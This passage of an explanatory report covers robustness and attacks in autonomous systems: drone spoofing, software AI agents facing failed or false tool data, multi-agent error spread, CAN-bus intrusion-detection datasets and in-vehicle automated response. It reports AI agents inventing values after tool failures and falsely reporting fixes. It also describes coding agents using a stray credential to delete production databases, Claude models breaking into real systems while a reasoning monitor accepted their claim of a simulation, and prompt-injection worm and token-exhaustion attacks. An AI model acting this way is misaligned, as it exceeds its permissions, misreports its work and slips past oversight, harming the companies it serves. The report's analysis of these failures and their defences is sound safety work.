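Under a stricter rule, each drone ignored a teammate's data until it had seen the teammate's body or two trusted witnesses had reported seeing it. This brought false cells back to the normal level in most tests. An attacker could evade the rule by placing invented drones 0.3 metres from real ones, so that a witness saw a body in roughly the right place. The researchers then let each body count for only one identity, which removed the extra false cells. But a 0.3-metre margin is small, because a drone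 flying at 1.5 metres per second covers it in a fifth of a second, and the simulated drones knew their own positions exactly.

The witness rule left 1,386 false cells in a typical map when two compromised drones each invented four teammates. Both attackers are physical drones, so other drones accept them as witnesses. Mahesh and colleagues think each probably vouched for the other's inventions. Requiring three witnesses would stop two attackers from doing this, but honest drones would wait longer for their teammates to use their data.

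## Do AI agents that act through software face the same risks?

Missing or false data can lead an AI agent that works only through software to delete a company's records, even though the agent cannot crash as a car or drone can.

At each step, an AI agent calls a tool, such as a database search, and reads the result before choosing the next call. Like a self-driving car, it needs complete, recent data, and an attacker who can block or falsify a tool's output can influence its actions.

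Some of the risks are different for these agents. Without new measurements, a conventional controller can only hold its last command or follow a prediction, whereas a language model can still write a plausible answer to almost any question. A false report can mislead a car about its surroundings, but because a language model receives both data and instructions as text, a sentence hidden in a web page can also give an agent a new task. This attack is called *prompt injection*. Agents are safer in one respect, because most can stop at any moment without endangering anyone, although a half-finished task may leave records in disorder.

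### From a failed lookup to a deletion

Suppose a company hosts online shops and tells an agent to check that a backup exists, then delete the records of every shop with yearly sales below $40,000.

| Step | What the tool returns | What the agent does | The truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up sales | Half of the rows, marked as a success | Adds them up to $32,000 | Sales were $48,750 |
| Check the backup | A success message with an empty date | Writes that the last backup ran overnight | There is no backup |
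| Delete the records | A success message | Reports that the task is complete | A healthy shop has lost its records |

The sales figures come from *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), which uses them to show how an agent can report half the data as the total. The backup and the deletion are hypothetical.

The wrong total is hard to detect because the agent correctly added up the rows it received, so someone would have to know how many rows to expect. The invented backup is easier to catch because no date appears in the tool's reply. Neither mistake does harm until the agent deletes the records, which causes permanent harm.

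### Tools that fail silently

Kaynar and colleagues gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web services, and set up a tool failure in each of 2,100 runs. The agents still got the right answer in 46% of runs. In 37% they gave no result, usually reporting that the data was unavailable, and in 17% they stated a wrong answer as fact. The rate of wrong answers ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 26% for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model.

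The kind of failure mattered more than the choice of model, though neither explained most of the variation. When the tool returned partial data, 38% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer, compared with 15% when the system denied access to a file. In 91% of the runs with partial or garbled data, agents repeated the call at most once. When the researchers changed only the reply and kept the tool and timing the same, 35% of runs with partial data ended in wrong answers, compared with 16% of runs with an explicit refusal.

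In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) found a similar pattern in 1,920 trials with six models. The agents treated the tool's reply as a problem in 91% of trials with an explicit error and 59% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 27% of trials where nothing was wrong, so they probably detected fewer than 59% of the wrong values. Adding an instruction to check every result made no measurable difference for the two models tested with it.

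It is unclear whether more reasoning helps. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from reasoning in writing before each action, wrong answers rose from 17% to 26%. But Kraishan found that models trained to reason at length flagged fewer problems than their ordinary counterparts, by about nine percentage points. The ordinary models also had instructions to work step by step, and Kraishan counted only problems the models mentioned, so the two results may not conflict.

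*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI models respond when a tool's reply contains no usable answer. A response counted as dishonest if it stated an unsupported value or gave a false reason for withholding one. With a typical business prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no dishonest responses when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success, 45% of responses were dishonest if the values were blacked out, 19% if they were stale and 3.5% if the reply broke off early. The definition also covers responses that merely repeat a placeholder such as "[REDACTED]", so the 45% does not measure invented values alone.

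Cut-off replies did the most damage in the study by Kaynar and colleagues and the least in the study by Sethi and colleagues. This is probably because the cut-off replies in the first study still contained a plausible set of rows, while those in the second ended before the requested value, which was then visibly missing. None of the three studies used the strongest models of late 2026, which may make fewer such mistakes.

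### Data that changes before the agent acts

The AWS failure began when a program acted on an out-of-date check, and agents can make the same mistake. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to repair a database while a hidden process restored the fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault as resolved, each time after a test that happened to succeed before the fault returned. Without the hidden process, the agent repaired the database and reported the result correctly in all 17 runs.

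The usual safeguard is to check the data again at the moment the agent writes its change. Suppose an agent reads version 17 of a data file, sees that the file has passed its quality test and decides to publish it. Before the agent acts, another program saves version 18, which may only add a harmless note or may record that the file has now failed the test. A *version check* blocks the agent in both cases, while a *condition check* blocks it only if the file no longer meets the requirements for publishing.

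*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared the version check and the condition check on a real database. When a change was harmless, the version check still blocked the agent 80% of the time, while the condition check never did. Both stopped every unsafe action covered by the listed conditions. The researchers then tested five unlisted hazards, and the condition check failed to stop any of them.

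Safety also depends on whether the model or the surrounding software keeps track of the version number. When the model had to supply it, some models wrote a number they had not seen, and 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe action, compared with none when the software recorded it. The models' stated confidence was no use as a warning, because it was in the highest band for 87% of the proposed actions.

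Some agents present old data as current even when the data includes its date. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a test in which a tool returned India's 2011 census figure to agents asked for the current population. Three of five agents passed the figure on as current, although the tool's reply included the year.

An attacker can exploit the delay between when an agent reads information and when it acts on it. A browser agent may take several seconds to decide what to click, and *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) points out that the page can change during that time. *Mind the Gap* (2025) counted possible gaps of this kind, not successful attacks, and found them in 56 of 66 agent tasks.

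### Loops and exhausted budgets

Companies pay for language models by the *token*, a word or part of a word. An agent usually sends the model everything that has happened so far with each new call, so the company pays for the same tool output again and again. If the task takes P tokens to describe, each tool reply adds T tokens and the agent makes N calls, the total input is

N × P + [N(N − 1) / 2] × T

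With P = 2,000 and T = 10,000, ten calls use 470,000 tokens and twenty use 1.94 million, so doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the bill.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, turned this into an attack. Their attacker controls the replies of one tool that the company already uses, pads them with text and encourages the agent to ask for another page. In the most extreme of 243 runs, the total input was 14,293 times the size of the first call. But the most expensive attack cost only $3.40, compared with at most 2.5 cents for a normal session, so an attacker would need many sessions to do serious financial damage.

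Like a fail-closed check, a spending limit stops the agent once the attack has used up its budget. This keeps the costs from growing further, but the agent stops before finishing its task, so the attack becomes a denial of service.

Deleting old tool output would reduce the bill, but the agent may still need that output. In tasks that depended on earlier results, agents succeeded in only 2 of 12 when the software deleted the history, and in 10 or 11 when it compressed the history. Zhang and colleagues found a relevant safeguard in only 17 of 95 public programs that connect agents to tools, and only one of those 17 limited costs.

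Agents can also get stuck without an attacker. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that nothing reliably ends. They confirmed 68 in 47 projects, fewer than 1% of those searched, though they could only find loops visible in the code. In one confirmed loop, the program keeps calling the model for as long as the model requests web searches, with no maximum. Popular agent frameworks offer limits, but developers leave them out or put them in the wrong place. Someone who can influence what an agent reads might be able to trigger such a loop deliberately.

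An attack can make an agent more expensive to run without stopping it from reaching correct answers. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes one that made agents use far more tokens. Monitoring software rarely flagged it, so a customer might not notice anything wrong until the bill arrived.

### Errors that pass between agents

Companies sometimes split a task among several agents, for example one that searches, one that writes and one that checks. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted the messages between such agents in more than 29,000 runs. The messages went missing, arrived late or lost part of their content. In a fifth of the failed runs with complete records, there was no sign of the failure when it occurred. The share was 76% when messages had lost part of their content.

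How well a team copes with a faulty agent depends on the team's structure. In a *sequential* (or *linear*) team, each agent passes its work to the next. In a *flat* team, all agents exchange messages, and in a *hierarchical* team, one agent directs the others or judges their work. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) made one agent in each team produce errors. It used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old.

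| Team structure | Tasks completed despite message faults (Zhou and colleagues) | Loss of performance with one faulty agent (Huang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 53.0% | 10.5% |
| Sequential | 3.3% | 23.7% |
| Hierarchical | 3.2% | 5.5% |

The two studies' findings on hierarchical teams conflict, but their explanations are similar. The flat teams of Zhou and colleagues did well when the final agent could get the missing evidence by another route. The hierarchical teams of Huang and colleagues did well because the top agent could compare several versions of the answer. A second source of the same information seems to help, whatever the team's structure. It stops helping if one fault affects both sources, as in common-cause failures in cars.

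Better models may not solve this. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, identified 14 ways agent teams fail, including poor communication and inadequate checking of results. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they concluded that stronger models would not be enough and that how the team is organised matters too. Newer results from Zhou and colleagues support this for message faults. Switching to a flat team rescued 19% to 27% of the failed runs, while switching to another language model rescued at most 4.5%.

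People may not notice an error until long after it occurs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced failed runs and found a median of five steps between the first mistake and the first visible symptom. Invented facts usually surfaced within a few turns, while misread tool results tended to go unnoticed for longer. Checking every message between agents can reduce the spread of errors, but *From Spark to Fire* (2026) notes that it slows the team down.

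Malicious instructions can spread in the same way. An attacker can plant an instruction for each agent that reads it to copy it into messages to other agents, as a computer worm copies itself between machines. *AgentWorm* (2026) demonstrates such an attack. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that when agents from different organisations exchange messages, a company cannot see or control how an infection reaches its own agents. As with cars, a valid signature would prove only which agent sent the message.

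### Incidents in real systems

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, described the event in a public post quoted in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* and in other outlets.

The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. According to Gizmochina, it searched the code, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume holding the real customer data at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The same command wiped the volume's backups, and the company was offline for 30 hours. Crane said the newest copy he could recover was three months old, globalcommunityweekly reports in *AI Agent Deletes Startup's Database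 In 9 Seconds, Founder Says*. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive later helped to restore data, so the recovery depended on people.

A similar incident occurred in July 2025, when entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from the software company Replit. Fortune (2025), drawing on Lemkin's posts, reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a declared freeze on all changes. The freeze evidently did not limit what the agent could do.

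Both events were accidents, and an attacker would still need a way to steer the agent, for instance by prompt injection.

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that when Crane asked the PocketOS agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed, skipped basic checks and assumed the wrong scope for its command. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, a view Anthropic reached after first taking its models' statements largely at face value.

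Anthropic's September 2026 report examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed individual tool replies to fresh copies of the model without the earlier history, the copies were much more likely to identify the replies as coming from real systems. An early false statement about the environment may therefore affect how a model interprets what follows.

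The false statement explains only part of the models' behaviour. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because the model could reach it. Anthropic blames biased reasoning and recklessness in the models as well as the faulty setup. An operator cannot make an environment safe by telling an agent that it is a test environment.

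### Defences when nobody can approve

*Narrow permissions* limit the damage from any mistake. The PocketOS agent could not have deleted the database without the token, so the limits have to apply to every credential the agent can find, not only those it receives for the task. But an agent without enough access cannot ask for more when no one is there. In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, agents that were denied access to a file completed only 7% of tasks. When the researchers let them change the file permissions themselves, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on these tasks rose from 10% to 82%. This initiative was useful in the tests, but the PocketOS agent also got around an access problem by itself.

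*Reversible actions* suit software well, because a program can keep deleted records for 30 days, while nobody can undo a collision. But the delay helps only if somebody checks the records before the deletion becomes final. Payments, emails and leaked data are also hard to take back. Some actions destroy information unexpectedly. *InfraBench* (2026) describes a repair task in which opening a damaged database can erase the data needed to restore it.

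*Typed tool errors* identify the kind of failure, so the agent does not have to work it out. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) distinguishes temporary errors, which call for another attempt, from errors that the agent can correct and errors that it cannot. For the last kind, the agent should stop and tell the user, but this achieves little if the user is away. Retrying automatically is also risky, because if a payment went through but the confirmation was lost, a retry would make the payment again.

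The evidence for clear error signals is strong. Sethi and colleagues added an instruction that made the model write "OK" or "FAILED" before each answer, and dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined included instructions for what the model should do after a failed call. But every tool in their tests failed, so the results do not show how often a model would write "FAILED" when the data was good. A tool also can't report a failure it doesn't detect, and an attacker who controls a tool can label false data a success.

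Software can also check the agent's answer. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that looks for the agent's figures in the tool output and uses a second model to help send doubtful work back. It cut confident wrong answers from 17% to 11%, but only from 38% to 32% when the data was partial. In the shop example, such a monitor could catch the invented backup but would probably accept the $32,000.

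*Spending limits* work without supervision, but nobody is there to raise the limit when a legitimate task runs long. An agent that stops halfway through moving records may leave some in both places and others in neither. A limit therefore needs a reserve so the agent can finish or undo the current step.

*Approval for irreversible steps* is the safeguard that weakens most without human oversight. Crane complained that Railway carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. If nobody is there to answer, a request for approval either blocks the task or gives no protection because the system approves it automatically after a while. Even a person who is present may not help much if the request shows only the agent's summary, such as "sales $32,000, backed up overnight", so the approver needs to see the original data.

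A second model could act as the approver. Anthropic tested this on three of its incidents and found the software that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product would have stopped two. Another monitor, which read the models' reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the written claim that the environment was simulated.

An agent that runs unattended should probably not have permission to take irreversible steps. The agent in the example could take the shop offline, keep its records, and add the deletion to a list for someone to review. The company would pay for some extra storage, but if the total was wrong, the shop would lose a few days of sales instead of all its data.

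## Why is attack data scarce, and what does that do to detection?

A car's intrusion detection system, like a monitor for AI agents, has to recognise an attack without a person watching. The second sense of data availability is the supply of recorded or simulated attacks for building and testing such a system.

Much of the research on vehicles concerns CAN, the shared line that connects a car's small computers. Each CAN message carries an identifier and up to eight bytes of data. Most identifiers appear at a steady rate, often 10 to 100 times a second, so an extra message disrupts the timing.

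### How a detector learns

A *supervised* detector learns from recordings that label each message as normal or malicious. An *anomaly detector* learns only from normal traffic and raises an alarm when new traffic differs enough from it. A *specification-based* detector uses rules that engineers write by hand instead of learning from data. For example, a rule might set how many bytes a message with a certain identifier must contain.

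Scarce attack data affects supervised detectors most, but anomaly detectors also need attacks for testing and often for setting the alarm threshold. Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026), in *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, compared five anomaly detectors. For those that produce a score, they chose the threshold that worked best on the labelled attacks, but a car in service has no such labels.

No recording can contain an attack that nobody has invented yet. Tsai and colleagues consider anomaly detectors better than other detectors at catching new attacks. They add that normal driving is hard to model, and that errors in the model cause false alarms and missed attacks.

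### Why realistic recordings are rare

Anyone can plug a device into a car's diagnostic port and flood the CAN line. Subtler attacks take far more work, according to *Addressing the Lack of Comparability & Testing in CAN Intrusion Detection Research* (Verma, Iannacone and colleagues, 2020), because manufacturers keep the meaning of the data bytes secret and change it between models. Researchers therefore have to decode the bytes again for each car.

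The hardest kind of attack to detect is a *masquerade attack*, in which the attacker silences one computer and sends false messages under its identifier at the usual rate. Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek made a Toyota Prius brake by flooding its network with false collision-prevention messages. Flooding failed on a Jeep Cherokee, which switched off collision prevention when it received conflicting messages, so they silenced the real sender first.

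Such experiments are also dangerous. A flood can make a car shut down, roll to a stop and stay off until the driver removes and reinserts the key. Other attacks can permanently disable one of the car's computers. Safe tests require a closed track or a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place, and most researchers have neither. Publishing the results is also legally risky, because manufacturers regard their message formats as intellectual property and may sue. Hamad and Steinhorst give similar reasons and add that safety-critical systems face further regulatory hurdles.

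Manufacturers know their own message formats, but they also lack attack data. *Alleviating Attack Data Scarcity* (Sundfeldt, Widstam and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem at the truck maker Scania, where safety, cost and ethics limit what engineers can try on a test vehicle. Buying a finished detector is also difficult because it would reveal sensitive details of the network to the supplier.

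Criminals have attacked CAN too, but they do not publish recordings of these attacks. Sundfeldt and colleagues mention thieves who stole a Toyota RAV4 by sending forged messages that seemed to come from another of the car's computers.

### What the datasets leave out

In 2023 Hamad and Steinhorst argued that few datasets were suitable for testing learned detectors, that many of these lacked details of the attacks, and that datasets for autonomous vehicles often covered only one or two sensors. Since then, Lampe and Meng (2023) have recorded attacks on several vehicles in *can-train-and-test*, and Hermann, Remmers and colleagues (2026) have simulated false messages between vehicles in *VeReMi NextGen*. The table compares these two datasets with the older Car-Hacking dataset and with ROAD, by Verma and colleagues.

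| Dataset | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Car-Hacking (2018) | One Hyundai Sonata, four kinds of injected messages, 300 bursts of each | Subtle attacks, and attacks on a moving car |
| ROAD (2020) | One car, about 3.5 hours of traffic, attacks with a confirmed effect on the car | Other cars, and real masquerade attacks |
| can-train-and-test (2023) | Four vehicles from two manufacturers, nine attacks, many of them on the road | Masquerade attacks that silence the real sender |
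| VeReMi NextGen (2026) | Simulated traffic in the German city of Ingolstadt, 15 kinds of attack | Recordings from real vehicles |

A serious flaw in the Car-Hacking dataset is that its makers recorded normal traffic while the car was driving and attacks while it stood still, so a detector could score well by learning to tell a parked car from a moving one. The attacks are also crude. Hegde, Reddy and Sheelavant (2026) point out in *Behavioral Residualization for Unsupervised Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN Networks* that a rule that looks for an unknown identifier, an unusually frequent one or a byte that never changes achieves a nearly perfect score. Yet researchers still test new detectors on the dataset, including those in *Deep Defence on Wheels* (2026) and *CANMentor* (2026).

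ROAD is more demanding. Its subtlest attacks send one false message right after each real one and change only the necessary part of the data. To imitate a masquerade attack, the researchers later deleted the real messages from the recording. ROAD also contains a real attack that injects no messages, but its labels are not public, so *CANMentor* leaves it out.

The shortage that Hamad and Steinhorst described has therefore narrowed. Data on crude attacks is now plentiful, but all four datasets still lack real masquerade attacks. They also lack camera and LiDAR data, so they can't be used to train a detector that compares a driverless car's network traffic with its sensor data.

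### Testing on another car or another attack

Researchers usually report an *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of attacks that the detector catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Koltai and colleagues trained their five detectors on normal traffic only and ran them on seven datasets, though not every detector could use every dataset. Each did well on the data its inventors had used but often poorly on other data. One, which checks the order of identifiers, reached a balanced accuracy (guessing would give 50%) of 99.8% on a Volvo and 55.6% on ROAD. Another scored an F1 of 0.89 on a Renault Clio and 0.30 on an Opel Astra. The attacks on these two cars were identical, so the difference probably comes from the cars' normal traffic.

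Hegde and colleagues tested whether a detector set up on one recording works on others without retraining. They set theirs up on the Car-Hacking recording with false engine speeds, where it caught 99.9% of the attacks. It caught only 4% of the random messages in a second recording and none of the false gear signals in a third. They conclude that it learned the shape of one attack. But the detector trains only on attack-free traffic, so differences in normal traffic between the recordings may also explain the poor results. Such differences would be a fault of the dataset.

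Moving the detector to another car caused the opposite problem, false alarms. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of normal traffic, it flagged all of it when moved from one dataset to another. Between a Hyundai Sonata and a Kia Soul, which share 22 identifiers, it still caught at least 94% of attacks but flagged 25% to 47% of normal traffic. Recalibrating it for the new data brought F1 back to between 0.66 and 0.88 on three of the four datasets. Since the detector learns from normal traffic alone, a manufacturer could presumably recalibrate it for each car model without attack recordings.

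Lampe and Meng divided their dataset to measure how well attack detection transfers to new vehicles and new attacks. On one part of it, the models they tested averaged an F1 of 0.50 for familiar vehicles and attacks, 0.46 for new attacks and 0.42 for new vehicles.

These scores may be a poor measure of how well a model catches attacks. Lampe and Meng report an accuracy and recall of 0.9889, a precision of 0.9779 and an F1 of 0.9834 for one model they call exceptional. A program that never raised an alarm would get the same figures if 98.89% of the messages were normal and the scoring software averaged the scores for normal and malicious messages, weighted by the number of each. The model may still have caught some attacks, but there is no way to tell from these scores.

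### Two false alarms a second

Suppose a car's CAN line carries 2,000 messages a second and a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of normal messages. The detector would raise two false alarms a second, or 7,200 an hour. The message rate is realistic, because Sundfeldt and colleagues give average intervals of just under half a millisecond for three ordinary cars. In Scania's data, a message arrives every 0.095 milliseconds, so the same error rate would produce about 38,000 false alarms an hour.

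To raise only one false alarm in 1,000 hours of driving, the first detector would have to wrongly flag no more than one message in 7.2 billion. ROAD's three hours of normal traffic are too few to confirm such a rate.

Test data also makes alarms look more trustworthy than they would be on the road. If a share q of messages is malicious, and the detector catches a share r of these and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

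precision = rq / [rq + f(1 − q)]

*Time-Based CAN Intrusion Detection Benchmark* (Blevins, Moriano and colleagues, 2021) tested detectors on part of the ROAD dataset in which 3.9% of messages were attacks. If a detector caught 99% of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of normal messages, about 98% of its alarms on that data would be correct. In a car where one message in a million is malicious, only about one in a thousand of the same detector's alarms would be correct. VeReMi NextGen also overrepresents attacks, since a fifth of its vehicles are attackers.

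Most of the detectors that Blevins and colleagues tested raise an alarm only after repeated signs of trouble, such as three suspicious messages in a row with the same identifier. An attacker usually has to keep injecting messages to override the real ones, so waiting for repeated signs delays detection by only a fraction of a second. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur once in a billion messages, or about every 139 hours at 2,000 messages a second. They probably are not independent, because an unusual manoeuvre or a loose connector can disturb many messages at once.

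An analyst who receives 7,200 alarms can see that they all concern one identifier and treat them as a single fault. If alarms trigger automatic action, such as braking, nobody sorts them first. Even with one false alarm per 1,000 hours of driving, a fleet of 1,500 cars on the road would produce one about every 40 minutes. A software update that slightly changed the timing of a message could set off the alarm in every car on the same day.

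An attacker may also cause false alarms on purpose, so that the car's own defences cause harm. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (Hossain and Moriano, 2026) examines attacks that make small changes to normal messages so that they look malicious. In its main scenario, the attacker knows how the detector works, which an outsider often would not.

### Simulated and synthetic attacks

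A *digital twin* is a software copy of a physical system, usually kept up to date with measurements from the original. Engineers can attack the copy without endangering anyone, and Hamad and Steinhorst think such simulation may be the best source of attack data.

Most of the practical evidence comes from industrial plants. *A Digital Twin to Improve Cyber-Social Impact* (2026) reviews studies in which detectors built on digital twins recognised attacks on a filling plant and a water-treatment system. Another detector caught floods of traffic but had trouble with the quieter scans that attackers use to explore a network. For road vehicles, *OpenCAMS* (2025) only proposes putting malware into a twin of a car's network to see how a detector reacts. Gaber and colleagues have made a labelled dataset that follows each simulated attack from the false message to the vehicle's movement, so testers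 can distinguish a missed attack that had no effect from one that made a car brake.

Engineers can validate a digital twin by running the same attack on the twin and the real machine and comparing the traffic, or by training a detector on simulated attacks and testing it on real ones. Both tests require some real recordings, so a twin reduces the need for them but does not eliminate it. Hamad and Steinhorst list validation as an unsolved problem.

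Scania used a cheaper method, adding synthetic attacks to recordings of normal traffic. To simulate a flood of false messages, its generator copies the pattern of real floods from a public dataset of three cars. Scania's traffic is about five times as dense, so the generator shortens the gaps between false messages to a fifth of their original length. It then inserts bursts of four to six seconds and varies their timing.

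Two detectors trained on this data missed 0.2% and 0.4% of attacks in the held-out test data, with false-alarm rates of 0.09% and 0.01%. But the same generator produced the training and test attacks, so the results show that a detector can learn the generator's attacks, not that it would recognise a real one. Sundfeldt and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe the attacks' effects on the vehicle. If the lower false-alarm rate applies to single messages, it would still produce about one false alarm a second at Scania's message rate.

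Neural networks can also generate examples. *VehiGAN* uses two networks, one that produces artificial data and one that is trained to distinguish it from real data, to make up for the shortage of examples of rare kinds of false messages between vehicles. This can add variety to known attacks, but there is little reason to expect it to produce a method that nobody has thought of.

### Sharing recordings or models

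Manufacturers could pool their attack recordings, but they would have to reveal secret message formats or disguise the data, as was done for the ROAD dataset. The benefit may be small because cars differ so much. Even the two Chevrolets in can-train-and-test share only some identifiers. A description of how an attack works would probably be more useful than the raw recording, because each manufacturer could use it to reproduce the attack on its own vehicles.

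In *federated learning*, each participant trains a copy of a detector on its own data and sends only the changes in the model to a central server, which combines them, so the data stays private. However, if no participant has recorded a certain attack, combining their models does not add examples of it. A compromised participant can also send harmful changes. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) tests a related way of passing on what a detector has learned, using an earlier VeReMi dataset in which 30% of the simulated vehicles misbehave.

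A fair test of either approach would exclude one manufacturer's vehicles from training and use them only for testing. Hegde and colleagues' results suggest that a detector would fail this test unless engineers recalibrated it.

### Rules that need no attack examples

A specification-based detector doesn't need attack data because its rules describe correct behaviour. Simple rules can also catch attacks that a learned detector misses. Hegde and colleagues' detector scored an F1 of only 0.02 on the flooding attacks in the Car-Hacking dataset, which the crude rule described earlier catches almost perfectly.

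Simple rules that check a message's identifier, length and timing miss a masquerade attack, because all three are correct. Rules based on physics can detect more. For example, a car's four wheels should turn at nearly the same speed on a straight road, and one of ROAD's attacks sends four different speeds. But the wheels also turn at different speeds when a car skids, so the rule needs an exception, which an attacker could exploit.

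The published evidence for such detectors is weak. Koltai and colleagues tried to reproduce SAIDuCANT, a specification-based detector that checks message timing, and found that its paper apparently swapped the number of detected attacks with the number of normal messages correctly accepted. Correcting this changed the results substantially. SAIDuCANT's developers confirmed the inconsistency, but by then other researchers had cited the paper widely.

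*Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* (2026) uses a language model to help write rules that detect attacks on internet-connected household and industrial devices. The rules caught 81.5% of attacks with no false alarms. But the system derived the rules from those same attacks, so it still needs attack examples, and the test does not show how the rules would handle a new attack.

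Handwritten rules are easier to validate than learned ones. Engineers can break each rule to check that the alarm goes off, and they can count false alarms during ordinary driving, but neither test can reveal an attack that obeys all the rules.

Any detector can also run in a real vehicle before it controls anything. *Benchmarking Frameworks and Comparative Studies of Controller Area Network (CAN) Intrusion Detection* (2024) describes a 2019 study that installed three commercial products in test vehicles. The products generally did better in the second phase of testing, but the study does not name the vendors or explain their methods. A robotaxi company could do the same on a larger scale by letting a detector record its alarms without acting on them. If 1,500 cars each drove ten hours a day, the company would collect 15,000 hours of normal traffic daily. A detector that raised one false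 alarm per 1,000 hours would produce about 15 a day, few enough for people to investigate each.

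## How can a system defend and repair itself without people?

An intrusion detection system only raises an alarm, and something else has to stop the attack. Carmakers currently leave this to remote staff at a security operations centre. Hamad and Steinhorst consider this too slow because connections fail, fleets send too much data and incidents can take weeks to resolve.

Better networks and more staff could ease the problems with connections and data, but they would do less to shorten the weeks of waiting for a fix, because engineers still have to find the flaw, write a patch and test it. Until then, the company can either let the vehicle drive with the compromised component or switch it off, and neither is a good option for a component such as the front camera.

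### Choosing a response inside the vehicle

Hamad, Finkenzeller and colleagues (2024), in *REACT*, built a program that lets a vehicle choose its own response. It works in five steps:

1. The detector reports which component is under attack and what the attack has done: falsified information, disturbed timing, leaked information, made something unavailable or changed its behaviour.
2. REACT estimates the risk by adding scores for safety, money, operation, privacy and the car's current speed.
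3. From a list of 33 responses, such as restarting a component, isolating it or using a second data source, it picks the one with the highest benefit whose cost is below the risk score.
4. It checks that the response is possible. If there is no second sensor to switch to, for example, it tries the next-best response.
5. After a set time, it asks the detector whether the attack is over. If not, it lowers that response's benefit score and chooses again.

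REACT acts on the effects of an attack, so it can respond to an attack nobody has seen before, as long as the detector notices the effects.

The speed score is a simple form of *dynamic risk assessment*, estimating the danger in the present situation instead of using a figure from the design stage. The score is 0 below 30 km/h and rises in steps to 100 at 75 km/h. In one test, an attacker manipulated the front camera to change the car's acceleration. The total risk was 200 for a parked car and 300 at 100 km/h, but REACT chose the same response in both cases because the other scores were already high.

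The researchers ran REACT on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer about as powerful as the better chips in cars. They compared three methods of choosing a response, and the slowest took 30 ms on average, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 0.8 metres. The 30 ms excludes the time needed to detect the attack and carry out the response.

In the test of REACT, choosing the response with the highest benefit worked best. A method that chose the lowest cost kept repeating a failed response, and a weighted average sometimes chose a response with a higher cost than the attack. But experts set the costs and benefits in advance, and no vehicle carried out the responses. The test therefore shows that REACT ranks responses sensibly by its own scores, but it doesn't show whether those responses would stop an attack.

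REACT also treats every alarm as genuine, which is optimistic given the false-alarm rates of current detectors. An attacker can therefore trigger a response by deliberately causing an alarm. REACT randomly changes its scores by up to 20% after each success to make its responses less predictable, but in the camera test it still selected "safe mode" five times in a row because the next-best response scored far lower. An attacker who wants the car in safe mode only has to make the camera look compromised. Making the response short and easy to reverse would probably help more, because an attacker would then gain little by triggering it.

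### Responses that grow with the risk

Human drivers usually adjust to danger without stopping. They slow down in fog, and slow down more near a school. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) proposes that machines do something similar by continuously assessing both the danger around them and their own remaining abilities, then planning accordingly. A car with a weak LiDAR might continue slowly along an empty street but not past a school. The paper presents this as a vision, with some parts already developed.

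Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a graded response in simulation. Their system, RAIL, looks for three signs of trouble: the car does not follow the curve it planned, a collision is close, or the LiDAR data looks unusual. It gives each sign a value r between 0 and 1 and a weight w, with the weights adding up to 1, and calculates

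risk = 1 − (1 − w₁r₁)(1 − w₂r₂)(1 − w₃r₃)

When the risk score passes a threshold, RAIL mixes the driving software's command with a safer one, which counts for more as the risk rises. Wasif and colleagues say that one strong sign is enough to raise the score. But if the three signs are weighted equally, one at its maximum gives a risk of only 0.33, and all three give 0.70, so a single sign would trigger the mixing only if the threshold were below 0.33.

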